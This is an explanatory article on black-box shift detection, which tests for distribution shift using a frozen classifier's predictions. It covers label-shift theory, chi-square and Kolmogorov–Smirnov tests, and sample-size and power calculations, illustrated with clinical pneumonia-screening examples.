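# Black-box shift detection: testing for distribution shift with a classifier's own predictions

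## What is black-box shift detection?

Black-box shift detection is a statistical method for testing whether the data reaching a deployed classifier have changed. A classifier is a trained model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The method compares the classifier's outputs on recent cases with its outputs on older cases on which the developers have already checked its accuracy. Its main appeal is that it doesn't need the correct answers for the recent cases. Those answers often come late or never.

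*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduced the method with an imaginary clinic. In August, the developers train a pneumonia model on the past year's chest X-rays, and 0.1% of the patients in that data have pneumonia. For several months after deployment, the model flags roughly 0.1% of patients, but over one week in January it flags 5%. Nobody has altered the model, so the X-rays must be different, but the outputs alone don't show why. There may be an outbreak, or the clinic may have bought a scanner whose images the model tends to classify as pneumonia. If there is an outbreak, the true rate may well be above 5%, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to classify doubtful cases as negative.

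Confirmed diagnoses would settle the matter, but a hospital can't always get them in time. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, point out that outcomes such as death or a second cancer require long follow-up. Treatment can also hide whether a prediction was right. If staff give fluids after a model warns of a fall in blood pressure, and the patient stays well, nobody knows whether the warning was wrong or the fluids worked. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI models, therefore recommends monitoring substitutes, such as the distribution of predicted risks, while the labels are missing. Black-box shift detection formally tests whether the distribution of a model's predictions has changed.

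### The procedure

1. Freeze the classifier. The same model has to produce both sets of outputs, or else a software update would look like a change in the patients.
2. Choose a reference set: held-out cases from the data on which the developers validated the classifier. Training cases are a poor substitute, because classifiers tend to give more confident outputs on examples they have already fitted.
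3. Collect a deployment window, meaning a batch of recent cases without labels, such as last week's X-rays.
4. Run the classifier on both sets and keep the outputs.
5. Apply a two-sample test to the two sets of outputs. A two-sample test measures how far apart two samples are and works out how often chance alone would put them at least that far apart. If the answer is "less often than a limit fixed beforehand", raise an alarm.

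In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) used a reference set of 2,000 chest X-rays and windows of 100 to 1,000 images.

"Black box" means that the tester needs only the outputs of the classifier, which could be a neural network or a set of decision trees. The tester never has to see its weights, its training data or the features it computes, so a hospital can test a product whose maker keeps the internals secret, as long as it can run the product on a reference set or get the outputs from the maker. Lipton and colleagues also allow the classifier to be biased or inaccurate, provided that its predictions still carry enough information to separate the classes.

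Those outputs come in two forms. Many classifiers produce softmax scores, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each class, that add up to 1. An X-ray might get 0.93 for "no pneumonia" and 0.07 for "pneumonia". People read the scores as probabilities, though they may be inaccurate. The predicted label is normally the class with the highest score, here "no pneumonia". The label is coarser than the scores because X-rays that score 0.51 and 0.99 for "no pneumonia" get the same label.

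A confusion matrix is a table of how often a classifier predicts each class for examples of each true class. Suppose a reference set holds 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them with pneumonia, and the classifier flags 80 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 healthy ones. The column for pneumonia then contains 80% and 20%, and the column for healthy patients contains 5% and 95%. Filling in the matrix requires true labels only for the reference set. The matrix matters for the theory and for estimating how common each class has become, but the test doesn't use it.

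### What the test reports

The clinic hardly needs statistics to notice January's fiftyfold jump, but smaller changes are harder to judge. Suppose the model normally flags 0.1% of X-rays and the clinic takes 2,000 a week, so about two flags a week are normal. If the model flags five this week, the clinic has to judge whether something has changed or the increase is due to chance.

A test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that nothing has: the recent cases come from the same distribution as the reference cases. It then produces a p-value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define this as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. For the clinic, it is the chance of five or more flags in a week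 when the true rate is still 0.1%, which comes to about 0.053. For six flags it would be about 0.017. (This treats the 0.1% as known exactly. A real two-sample test also allows for chance in the reference set.)

The significance level, α, is the cut-off for the p-value, and the tester must choose it before looking at the data. At the usual α of 0.05, it takes at least six flags to raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate, or Type I error rate, is how often the test reports a shift when there is none. A valid test keeps that rate at or below α. But a clinic that tests every week at a false-alarm rate of 5% should still expect two or three false alarms a year.

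Power is how often the test detects a shift when there is one. It depends on the size of the shift and the number of cases. If the flagging rate doubles to 0.2%, the clinic's rule of six flags detects the change in only about 21% of weeks. With 20,000 X-rays a week and the same α, the test would detect it in about 97% of weeks. So when a test on a small window reports no shift, that is only weak evidence that no shift occurred.

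In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians, and found misunderstandings of p-values in every group. One common error is to treat the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The calculation that gives six flags a p-value of 0.017 assumes that nothing has changed, so 0.017 can't be the probability that nothing has changed. Greenland and colleagues add that a small p-value does not identify which assumption failed. If all six flagged X-rays come from repeat visits by one patient, the failed assumption is that the cases are independent, and the clinic's patients may not have changed.

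### Kinds of shift

A shift is any change in the joint distribution of an input x and its true label y. Researchers classify shifts by which part of that distribution changes and which part stays the same.

In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. In the January outbreak, for example, more patients have pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray. Medical writers call this prevalence shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. A clinic that starts to see older patients has a covariate shift if the probability of pneumonia given any particular X-ray is unchanged.

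The definitions of label shift and covariate shift are easy to confuse, and an example from Lipton and colleagues helps to distinguish them. Let the only input be whether the patient has a cough. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients cough. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.6%. When 5% have it, the probability is 24%. This is label shift, because pneumonia causes coughing as often as before and p(x|y) is constant. But p(y|x) has increased fortyfold for coughing patients, whereas covariate shift assumes that p(y|x) stays constant. Roschewitz and colleagues mistakenly define label shift with p(y|x) held constant, but their experiments simulate it by resampling cases by label, which does keep p(x|y) fixed.

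Whether label shift is a sensible assumption depends on whether the label causes the input or the reverse. It suits diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest checking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. For a skin lesion labelled by biopsy, it could not. The disease produced the appearance, so a change in how common the disease is does not change p(x|y). If the label is instead a dermatologist's judgment that the lesion looks "suspicious" in the image, editing the image could change it, and the argument for label shift no longer applies.

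Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the relation of label to input. As the cough example shows, label shift also changes p(y|x), but only because the class frequencies change, so writers generally reserve the term "concept shift" for cases where the link between input and label itself changes. *CheXstray* (2022), a study of drift monitoring for medical images, gives the example of a model that uses chest X-rays to predict which COVID patients will die. As treatment improves, patients with the same X-ray survive more often. Hospitals can also cause concept shift by adopting a new grading scale, so that the same image gets a different label.

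Subgroup shift means that a group already present in the reference data becomes more or less common. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, describe a screening model for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, that is validated on patients from many hospitals and then used in clinics that serve mostly one ethnic group. In their data, a model's sensitivity (the share of patients needing referral that it caught) ranged from 0.50 in one ethnic group to 0.79 in another. A change in the mix of patients could make the validated accuracy misleading, even if the model's performance on each group stays the same.

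Real shifts don't always fit a single category. Roschewitz and colleagues count both subgroup changes and new scanners as covariate shift. Castro and colleagues classify scanner changes separately, as acquisition shift, because the patients' anatomy is the same and only its measurement differs. The separate category seems safer because, after a change of scanner, the same pixels may represent different anatomy, so p(y|x) may have changed.

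### Where the method came from

The idea of estimating a disease's true frequency from imperfect test results is much older than deep learning. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of their estimator in 1966. A likelihood-ratio test for label shift dates from 2002, according to *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020), which adapts the problem to cases that arrive one at a time.

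The 2018 paper proposed its test for label shift. The null hypothesis is q(y) = p(y), which means that each class is as common in the deployment data (q) as in the reference data (p). Nobody can check this directly without labels. Lipton and colleagues proved that testing the predictions is enough under label shift if the classifier separates the classes well enough, because the class frequencies then match if and only if the frequencies of the predicted labels match.

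They also noticed, as a "surprising byproduct", that a real difference in a fixed classifier's outputs is evidence of some change in the inputs, whether or not the label-shift assumption holds. This is because the outputs cannot change if the inputs have not. The reverse does not follow, since inputs can change without affecting the outputs.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) extended this test into a general shift detector. Their null hypothesis is that the inputs have the same distribution, p(x) = q(x), and they assume nothing about the kind of shift. They also named the two versions in use today. The hard-label version, BBSDh, uses a chi-square test to compare the counts of predicted labels. The soft-score version, BBSDs, runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the softmax scores for each class and applies the Bonferroni correction, a stricter cut-off that accounts for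 running several tests. BBSDs did best overall in their comparison, and some later writers use "BBSD" to mean only that version. Roschewitz and colleagues do so, and credit the method to Rabanser and colleagues.

### Estimating frequencies and spotting odd cases

An alarm doesn't measure how common pneumonia has become. Estimating that is a separate task, for which Lipton and colleagues proposed a companion method, black-box shift estimation. The classifier that catches 80% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients flags 12.5% of patients in the reference set, where 10% have the disease. If it flags 27.5% in the deployment window, correcting for both kinds of error gives a true share of 30%, so the disease has tripled while the flags have only roughly doubled. This correction needs the confusion matrix and relies on the label-shift assumption. If the extra flags come from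 a new scanner, the 30% is meaningless, but the alarm still correctly indicates that something changed. Estimation has since become its own research subject, with methods such as the one in *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025).

The test also does not identify individual odd inputs. Outlier detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, does this by checking whether each case could plausibly have come from the reference data. Rabanser and colleagues state that their framework cannot decide this for any given sample. One upside-down X-ray among a thousand normal ones will barely move the distribution of outputs, so the test will almost certainly miss it. Outlier detection, in turn, can miss changes that are visible only across a batch. When a retinopathy model moves to a hospital that serves mostly one ethnic group, every image resembles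 images in the reference set, and only the proportions have changed. Koch and colleagues argue that a detector that examines images one by one cannot detect this shift.

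## Why do a classifier's predictions reveal a change in the labels?

Lipton and colleagues proved that, when a classifier is good enough, the frequencies of its predicted labels change if and only if the true class frequencies do. The test for label shift depends on this result.

### From true classes to predicted classes

Let y be the true class of a case and ŷ the class that the classifier predicts. As before, p stands for the reference data and q for the deployment data. The proof starts from a lemma, which says that under label shift

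q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y).

Under label shift, the classifier's error rates within each true class are the same on the new cases as on the old ones. This holds because a fixed classifier computes ŷ from the input x alone, so the true class y can affect the prediction only through x, and label shift keeps p(x|y) constant. For example, a classifier that caught 80% of sick patients and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy ones in the reference set will do so at the same rates in the new data.

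The next step is the law of total probability. To find the share of cases that receive prediction i, take each true class j, multiply its frequency by how often its members receive prediction i, and add up the results:

q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i | y = j) · q(y = j).

The terms p(ŷ = i | y = j) are the entries of the confusion matrix, with one column for each true class. If C is that matrix, then q(ŷ) = C q(y) for all the classes at once. The reference data obey the same equation with p in place of q, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

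q(ŷ) − p(ŷ) = C [q(y) − p(y)].

So the change in the predicted frequencies is C times the change in the true frequencies. If the true frequencies stay the same, the predicted ones do too. The converse requires C to be invertible, so that any change in the true frequencies also changes the predicted ones. Together, these give Proposition 4 of Lipton and colleagues, that q(y) = p(y) if and only if q(ŷ) = p(ŷ).

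A hospital could also compare the X-rays themselves, because under label shift their distribution changes only if the class frequencies do. But two-sample tests lose much of their power in high dimensions, and an X-ray has many thousands of pixels, whereas the predicted label is a single variable. The companion method, black-box shift estimation, multiplies the predicted frequencies by the inverse of C. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) puts confidence regions around such estimates, but still starts from an equivalent equation.

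### What the proof assumes

The lemma depends on the label-shift assumption, p(x|y) = q(x|y), which excludes any change in how the members of a class look, such as one caused by a new scanner. It also excludes a change in how ill the patients are, which is a serious restriction in medicine. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a test's sensitivity and its specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) often differ between populations. Many diseases lie on a continuum, and a test mostly misclassifies people near the cut-off, so its error rates depend on how many people are near it. The paper cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity.

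Sensitivity is typically higher and specificity lower where a disease is more common. When this happens, both changes add flags as the disease spreads, so the shift becomes easier to detect, although any estimate of its size will be wrong. But a drop in sensitivity can cancel out the effect of the extra cases. Suppose an outbreak raises the share of patients with pneumonia from 10% to 13.6%, but the cases are milder on the whole and sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. The model flags 12.5% of X-rays both before and after the outbreak, so the share flagged doesn't reveal it.

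Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the assumption by reweighting the reference cases to match the estimated new class frequencies, then comparing the reweighted inputs with the new inputs. If only the class frequencies have changed, the remaining difference should be about the size of the sampling error. In the outbreak of mild cases, this check might succeed where the flags fail, because the X-rays of pneumonia patients look different.

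The proof also requires every class in the deployment data to occur in the reference data, so it doesn't cover new diseases. The confusion matrix has no column for a disease absent from the reference data, so it can't be used to predict how the classifier will label patients with that disease. Those patients may change the number of flags, or the classifier may happen to spread them over the old classes in the usual proportions.

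Finally, the confusion matrix must be invertible, which developers can check on the labelled reference set before deployment. This condition excludes classifiers that cannot tell certain classes apart, but it does not require the classifier to be accurate.

### How much does an inaccurate classifier lose?

With two classes, the equation for the predicted frequencies becomes

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

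Sensitivity and specificity are constant under label shift, so

change in flag rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × change in prevalence.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review a 1978 method that uses this relation to correct survey results for testing errors.

For the classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the factor is 0.75, so a rise of 20 percentage points in prevalence adds 15 points to its flag rate. A much worse classifier, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 55%, has a factor of 0.15, so the same outbreak raises its flag rate by only 3 points. This change is a fifth as large, and because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, the clinic would need more than 25 times as many X-rays to detect it equally well.

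The method fails completely only when the factor is zero. A classifier that flags 30% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones will flag 30% of any population, however common the disease is. If the classifier flags healthy patients more often than sick ones, the factor is negative and the flag rate falls as the disease spreads. Edwards and colleagues note that their estimator still works in this case. The detection test also works, because it only requires the flag rate to change.

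The hard-label test doesn't require calibration either. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 70% of the X-rays that score 0.7 for pneumonia show pneumonia. A model whose scores are all much too high will flag too many patients, so it will have high sensitivity and low specificity. The equation still holds as long as those two rates stay constant, which they do under label shift.

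### When the classifier cannot separate two classes

With more classes, a classifier can be good at detecting some changes and blind to others. Let A be healthy patients, B patients with bacterial pneumonia and C patients with viral pneumonia. Suppose that viral pneumonia was rare in the training data, and the classifier has never learned to predict it:

| | True A | True B | True C |
|---|---|---|---|
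| Predicted A | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Predicted B | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| Predicted C | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the reference set, 80% of patients are healthy, 15% have bacterial pneumonia and 5% have viral pneumonia. The classifier predicts A for 78% of them and B for 22%. If viral pneumonia triples to 15% and bacterial pneumonia falls to 5%, the classifier still predicts A for 78% and B for 22%. The columns for B and C are identical, so moving patients from one class to the other cannot change these percentages, and collecting more X-rays wouldn't help the test detect the swap. The test can still detect a change in the overall proportion of patients with pneumonia.

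A confusion matrix can fail to be invertible even if no two columns are the same. Lipton and colleagues write that the condition holds if the classifier predicts each class more often for its own members than for the members of any other class. That is true with two or three classes, but here is a counterexample with four:

| | True A | True B | True C | True D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted A | 40% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
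| Predicted B | 10% | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Predicted C | 25% | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Predicted D | 25% | 25% | 10% | 40% |

Each class satisfies the paper's condition, since 40% is the largest number in every row. If each class makes up 25% of the cases, the classifier predicts each class 25% of the time. If A and B grow to 35% each while C and D shrink to 15% each, the classifier still predicts each class 25% of the time. A safer condition is that the classifier gets more than half of the cases right in every class, which guarantees that the matrix is invertible.

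An invertible matrix can still be close to non-invertible, as C would be if its columns for bacterial and viral pneumonia differed by one percentage point. The smallest singular value measures how close. A change in the class frequencies is a vector whose direction shows which classes grow or shrink and whose length shows by how much. Multiplying this vector by C changes its length by a factor that depends on its direction, and the smallest singular value is the smallest such factor. It serves the same purpose as sensitivity + specificity − 1 does with two classes. If it is zero, some change cannot be detected, and if it is near zero, some change is very hard to detect.

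Lipton and colleagues calculate the smallest singular value of a confusion matrix whose entries are shares of all cases, so the value also depends on how common the classes are. For a perfect classifier, it equals the frequency of the rarest class. They suggest choosing the classifier with the largest value, which developers can estimate from labelled reference data alone.

The researchers' evidence that the smallest singular value predicts the test's power comes from an experiment on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They removed 80% of the fives from the training and validation data but none from the test data, so fives were more common in the test data. They then trained a small neural network and used its outputs to test for the shift. After five passes through the training data, the test had much more power than after one, and the smallest singular value was higher too. The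 researchers call the singular value predictive "at least qualitatively", which seems fair. But training also makes a network more accurate, so this experiment can't show whether the singular value predicts power better than accuracy does. In the same set of experiments, the test had almost as much power as one that compared the true labels directly, but MNIST digits are easy to classify, so this is close to the best case.

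### When do soft scores help?

In the pneumonia example, the classifier never predicts viral pneumonia because another class always scores higher, but it may still give viral cases a higher viral score than other patients. Suppose the average viral score is 0.0125 among healthy patients, 0.16 among bacterial cases and 0.32 among viral cases. If the two kinds of pneumonia swap frequencies, the average viral score over all patients rises from 0.050 to 0.066. A test with enough cases will detect this small change, even though the proportions of predicted labels stay exactly the same.

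*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition that covers both predicted labels and scores. The output distributions for the different classes must be linearly independent, which means that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. Scores can meet this condition when predicted labels don't, because scores are more detailed. But if viral and bacterial pneumonia look exactly alike on an X-ray, they get the same scores, and no test on the classifier's outputs can separate them.

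There is also a deeper reason why scores suit label shift. Under label shift, the distribution of new inputs is q(x) = Σ q(y) p(x|y), where the sum runs over the classes. Bayes' rule says that p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y). Substituting this and dividing by p(x) gives

q(x)/p(x) = Σ w(y) p(y|x), where w(y) = q(y)/p(y).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an X-ray is under the new class frequencies than under the old ones. On the right, w(y) is how many times more common class y has become. If pneumonia goes from 10% to 30% of patients, w is 3 for pneumonia and about 0.78 for healthy patients. An X-ray with a 2% probability of pneumonia then has a ratio of 0.82, which is mild evidence against the shift. At 51% the ratio is 1.91, and at 99% it is 2.98.

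By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions depends on the data only through the likelihood ratio. Here the ratio depends on the X-ray only through the class probabilities p(y|x), so the true class probabilities keep all the evidence about label shift that the X-rays contain. Predicted labels lose some of that evidence, because the X-rays at 51% and 99% get the same label although their ratios are quite different. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* reaches the same conclusion for cases that arrive one at a time, and recommends labels only if the classes are perfectly separable.

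The likelihood-ratio test in Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker's *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002) uses this formula directly. It finds the class frequencies that make the new cases most probable, given the classifier's scores, and then checks whether these fit significantly better than the old frequencies. The paper tests the method on artificial data with a neural network trained on two equally common classes. At a significance level of 0.01, the test detected every change in the share of the first class in all ten repetitions, and it gave no false alarms in the ten repetitions without a change. The task was fairly easy, since each test set had 1,000 cases and the smallest shift was ten percentage points. Ten repetitions are too few to verify a false-alarm rate of 1%.

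### What real scores lose

A real classifier's scores only approximate the true class probabilities, and this affects some tests more than others. Saerens and colleagues put the scores into a formula that assumes they are correct, so if the scores are too high on average, their test may report a shift when there is none. The soft-score test avoids this problem because it compares the same classifier's scores on new and reference cases, and any constant bias is present in both.

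Errors that destroy information are more harmful. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, proves for two classes that a score keeps all the information about the label if it ranks cases in the same order as their true probabilities, so an overconfident classifier can be harmless if it gets the order right. A calibrated classifier can still lose information. Suppose half of a group of X-rays have a 20% probability of pneumonia and the other half 60%, and the classifier gives them all 0.4. The score is calibrated, because 40% of the group have pneumonia, but it doesn't distinguish the two halves. Tasche calls the resulting error "grouping loss" and warns that standard recalibration, which only adjusts the scores a classifier already gives, doesn't remove it.

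Garg and colleagues tested how an estimator of class frequencies performs when it uses a classifier's predicted labels instead of its scores. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs) and synthetic data, the likelihood method with recalibrated scores had a mean squared error up to ten times lower than the confusion-matrix method. This advantage disappeared when they gave the likelihood method only the predicted labels. This is good evidence that the difference came from replacing scores with labels, not from the choice of formula. The experiments concern estimation, so they don't show how much power a detection test would gain from using scores, but both tasks draw on the same information.

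The soft-score test also loses some evidence because it tests each class's scores separately instead of testing the whole vector. This loses nothing when there are two classes, since the scores add up to 1 and either one determines the other. But with ten classes, a shift may change every score only slightly, and the correction for multiple tests makes each small change harder to detect.

If the scores are calibrated as a vector, the only drawback of testing each class's scores separately is lower statistical power. Calibrated here means that, among all cases with the same list of scores, the classes occur in exactly those proportions. A result from Garg and colleagues then implies that any label shift that changes the distribution of the whole vector also changes the average score for at least one class, so the separate tests will detect the shift if they have enough cases. Without this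 calibration, detection isn't guaranteed.

### Without the label-shift assumption

Everything so far has assumed label shift, and a hospital usually can't be sure of that. Proposition 5 of Lipton and colleagues describes what remains without it. For any fixed classifier,

P = Q ⟹ p(x) = q(x) ⟹ p(ŷ) = q(ŷ),

where P and Q are the joint distributions of inputs and labels. Read backwards, the chain gives the byproduct described earlier: a change in the outputs proves a change in the inputs. The same argument works for scores. It needs no confusion matrix and no assumption about accuracy, but it no longer says that the class frequencies are what changed.

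The inputs can change while the predicted frequencies stay the same, because the frequencies measure only the share of inputs that falls into each predicted class. The inputs within a class may be completely different. Suppose a clinic that has only treated adults starts X-raying children too, and the model flags 12.5% of each group. The flag rate remains 12.5%, although half of the patients may now be of a kind the developers never tested the model on.

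## How does the chi-square test on predicted labels work?

The hard-label test, BBSDh, compares the counts of predicted classes in the reference set and the deployment window. Lipton and colleagues left the choice of two-sample test open and used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in their own experiment. Rabanser and colleagues chose Pearson's chi-square test, which suits predicted labels because its result doesn't depend on the order in which the classes are listed.

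### From counts to a p-value

Suppose pneumonia rises from 10% to 15% of a clinic's patients, and the clinic compares 1,000 reference X-rays with 1,000 recent ones. Its classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. In the reference set, it should flag 90 of the 100 patients with pneumonia and 90 of the 900 without, or 180 in all. In the recent set, it should flag 135 of the 150 with pneumonia and 85 of the 850 without, or 220 in all. Real counts will vary around these averages.

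The test starts from a table with two rows, one for each sample, and C columns, one for each class that the classifier can predict. Here C is 2. The numbers in parentheses are the expected counts, meaning the counts that would fit the null hypothesis best:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 180 (200) | 820 (800) | 1,000 |
| Deployment window | 220 (200) | 780 (800) | 1,000 |

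If nothing has changed, both samples have the same flag rate, and pooling them gives the best estimate of it. The classifier flagged 400 of 2,000 X-rays, or 20%, so each sample of 1,000 should contain about 200 flags. In general, the expected count for a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total.

The test statistic adds up the gaps between observed counts O and expected counts E over all the cells:

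X² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

Every count in the example differs from its expected count by 20. Dividing by E gives the flagged column more weight, because a gap of 20 is more surprising when the expected count is 200 than when it is 800. The two flagged cells contribute 2 each and the other two contribute 0.5 each, so X² is 5.0.

When both samples contain n cases, there is a shorter formula. Let p̂ᵢ be the share of the reference set that receives prediction i, and q̂ᵢ the share of the deployment window. The expected count is then n(p̂ᵢ + q̂ᵢ)/2 in both rows, each observed count is n(p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)/2 away from it in one direction or the other, and the sum simplifies to

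X² = n Σ (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)² / (p̂ᵢ + q̂ᵢ).

For the example, that is 1,000 × (0.04²/0.40 + 0.04²/1.60), which is again 5.0.

If there is no shift and the samples are large, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom. One degree is lost because the shares in each sample add up to 1, so the differences for all but one class determine the last. X² tends to be larger by chance when there are more classes, so the limit for an alarm is higher. At α = 0.05, the limit is 3.84 with two classes and 16.9 with ten.

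The clinic's X² of 5.0 exceeds 3.84 (p ≈ 0.025), so the test raises an alarm, though it would not at α = 0.01. X² squares the differences, so the clinic has to look at the table to see whether flags have become more or less common. With many classes, the cells with the largest contributions to X² show which predictions have changed most.

### How many cases does the test need?

A p-value of 0.025 makes the test look more dependable than it is, because the chi-square statistic of 5.0 comes from average counts, and actual counts vary a lot by chance. An alarm requires a difference of about 35 flags. The expected difference is 40, with a standard deviation of 18, so the test will miss this outbreak about two times in five.

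With two classes, the chi-square test is equivalent to the standard test for comparing two proportions, so the clinic can use the usual sample-size formula from clinical trials. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give it for two groups of n cases each. Writing f₁ and f₂ for the two flag rates and f̄ for their average, it is

n = [z₁ √(2f̄(1 − f̄)) + z₂ √(f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂))]² / (f₁ − f₂)².

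The constants are z₁ = 1.960 for α = 0.05 and z₂ = 0.842 for 80% power. The first term accounts for the difference needed to trigger an alarm, and the second adds a margin so that a real shift exceeds that difference 80% of the time.

The table shows the formula applied to three classifiers for the same rise in pneumonia, from 10% to 15%. The flags, X², p-value and power are for 1,000 X-rays in each sample.

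| Sensitivity and specificity | Expected flags | X² | p-value | Power | Cases per sample for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 → 150 | 11.4 | 0.0007 | 92% | 686 |
| 0.9 | 180 → 220 | 5.0 | 0.025 | 61% | 1,569 |
| 0.6 | 420 → 430 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 7% | 38,361 |

A classifier that is right 90% of the time therefore needs 2.3 times as many cases as a perfect one. Its flag rate rises by 4 points instead of 5, which multiplies the requirement by (5/4)², or about 1.6. False positives also push the flag rate up towards 20%, where sampling error is larger, and this multiplies the requirement by nearly 1.5. For the classifier that is right 60% of the time, the two multipliers are 25 and 2.2. With that classifier, the test has a power of 7%, barely above its 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed.

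When the disease is uncommon, false positives weaken the test more than missed cases do. Suppose one classifier never flags a healthy patient but misses 20% of pneumonia cases, while another catches every case but flags 20% of healthy patients. Both have a sensitivity + specificity − 1 of 0.8, the same as the middle classifier in the table, and the outbreak raises all three flag rates by 4 points. But the test needs only 882 patients per sample with the first classifier and 2,060 with the second, because the second's many false alarms add noise but no information about the outbreak.

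A clinic can reduce the number of recent cases it needs by using a larger reference set. *Effect of housing construction material on childhood acute respiratory infection*, a case-control study in Bangladesh, uses a version of the formula for groups of unequal size. With ten reference X-rays for every recent one, the classifier at 0.9 needs a window of about 840 recent X-rays instead of 1,569. Even an unlimited reference set would only reduce the window to about 760.

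*Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* (Lee, Kross and colleagues, 2023) made the same kind of calculation for a real classifier. A language model read hospital notes to identify whether doctors had discussed the goals of care with each patient, so that two groups in a trial of 2,512 patients could be compared. With perfect labels, the chi-square test would have had 80% power to detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points. The model had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 89.2%, which raised the detectable difference to 7.6 points. Getting back to 5.4 would take roughly twice as many patients. Instead, people checked the passages that the model flagged, which removed the false positives with little loss of power. Simulations with 10,000 runs for each setting agreed closely with the formula. However, they used the same error rates in both groups,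 so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show that real error rates stay constant.

With more than two classes, the power calculation uses the non-central chi-square distribution, which X² follows when there is a real difference. McDavid, Crane and colleagues (2013), in *Enhancing the Power of Genetic Association Studies*, explain that, for a given number of classes and significance level, power depends on a single number, λ, and always rises with it. For samples of equal size, the short formula gives λ when the true shares replace the observed ones. At α = 0.05, 80% power requires a λ of about 7.85 with two classes and 15.7 with ten. So if each case adds the same amount to λ in both tests, the ten-class test needs twice as many cases.

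### Does a worse classifier always mean a weaker test?

Classification errors do not cause extra false alarms as long as they are equally common in both samples, and they cannot increase power. Edwards, Haynes and colleagues (2005), in *Power and sample size calculations in the presence of phenotype errors*, attribute the first result to Bross and the second to Mote and Anderson. When Edwards and colleagues simulated genetic studies with misdiagnosed patients, the false-alarm rate stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the chosen α.

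Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, prove that for some label shifts, the p-value rises as the classifier's predictive power falls. They start from the equation derived earlier, in which the change in predicted frequencies is the confusion matrix times the change in true frequencies. They then weaken the classifier by giving each prediction a fixed probability of being replaced with a random label. As that probability approaches 1, the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix approaches zero. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. If the class frequencies shift along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, the change in predicted frequencies equals the true change times that eigenvalue. The predicted change therefore shrinks towards zero, and X² shrinks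 with it, while the true shift stays the same size.

The proof assumes label shift and an original confusion matrix that is invertible but close to non-invertible. It covers only shifts along that one eigenvector that keep every class frequency between 0 and 1. The restriction to one direction seems unnecessary when a classifier is weakened by replacing some of its predictions with random labels. Random labels come out in the same proportions whatever diseases the patients have, so a shift can change only the remaining genuine predictions. If 80% of the labels are random, any change in the predicted frequencies is a fifth of what it would have been. In the table, the classifier at 0.9 is a perfect classifier with 20% of its predictions replaced by coin tosses, and the one at 0.6 has 80% replaced.

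But a less accurate classifier can sometimes give the test more power. A model that labels every patient healthy is right for 90% of the reference set, the same accuracy as the classifier at 0.9, but the test can't detect an outbreak from its predictions because it never flags anyone. The classifier at 0.6 is right far less often, yet the test can detect an outbreak from its predictions, given enough X-rays. Mote and Anderson's result applies when someone adds errors to an existing classifier's predictions, whereas two unrelated classifiers may make different errors.

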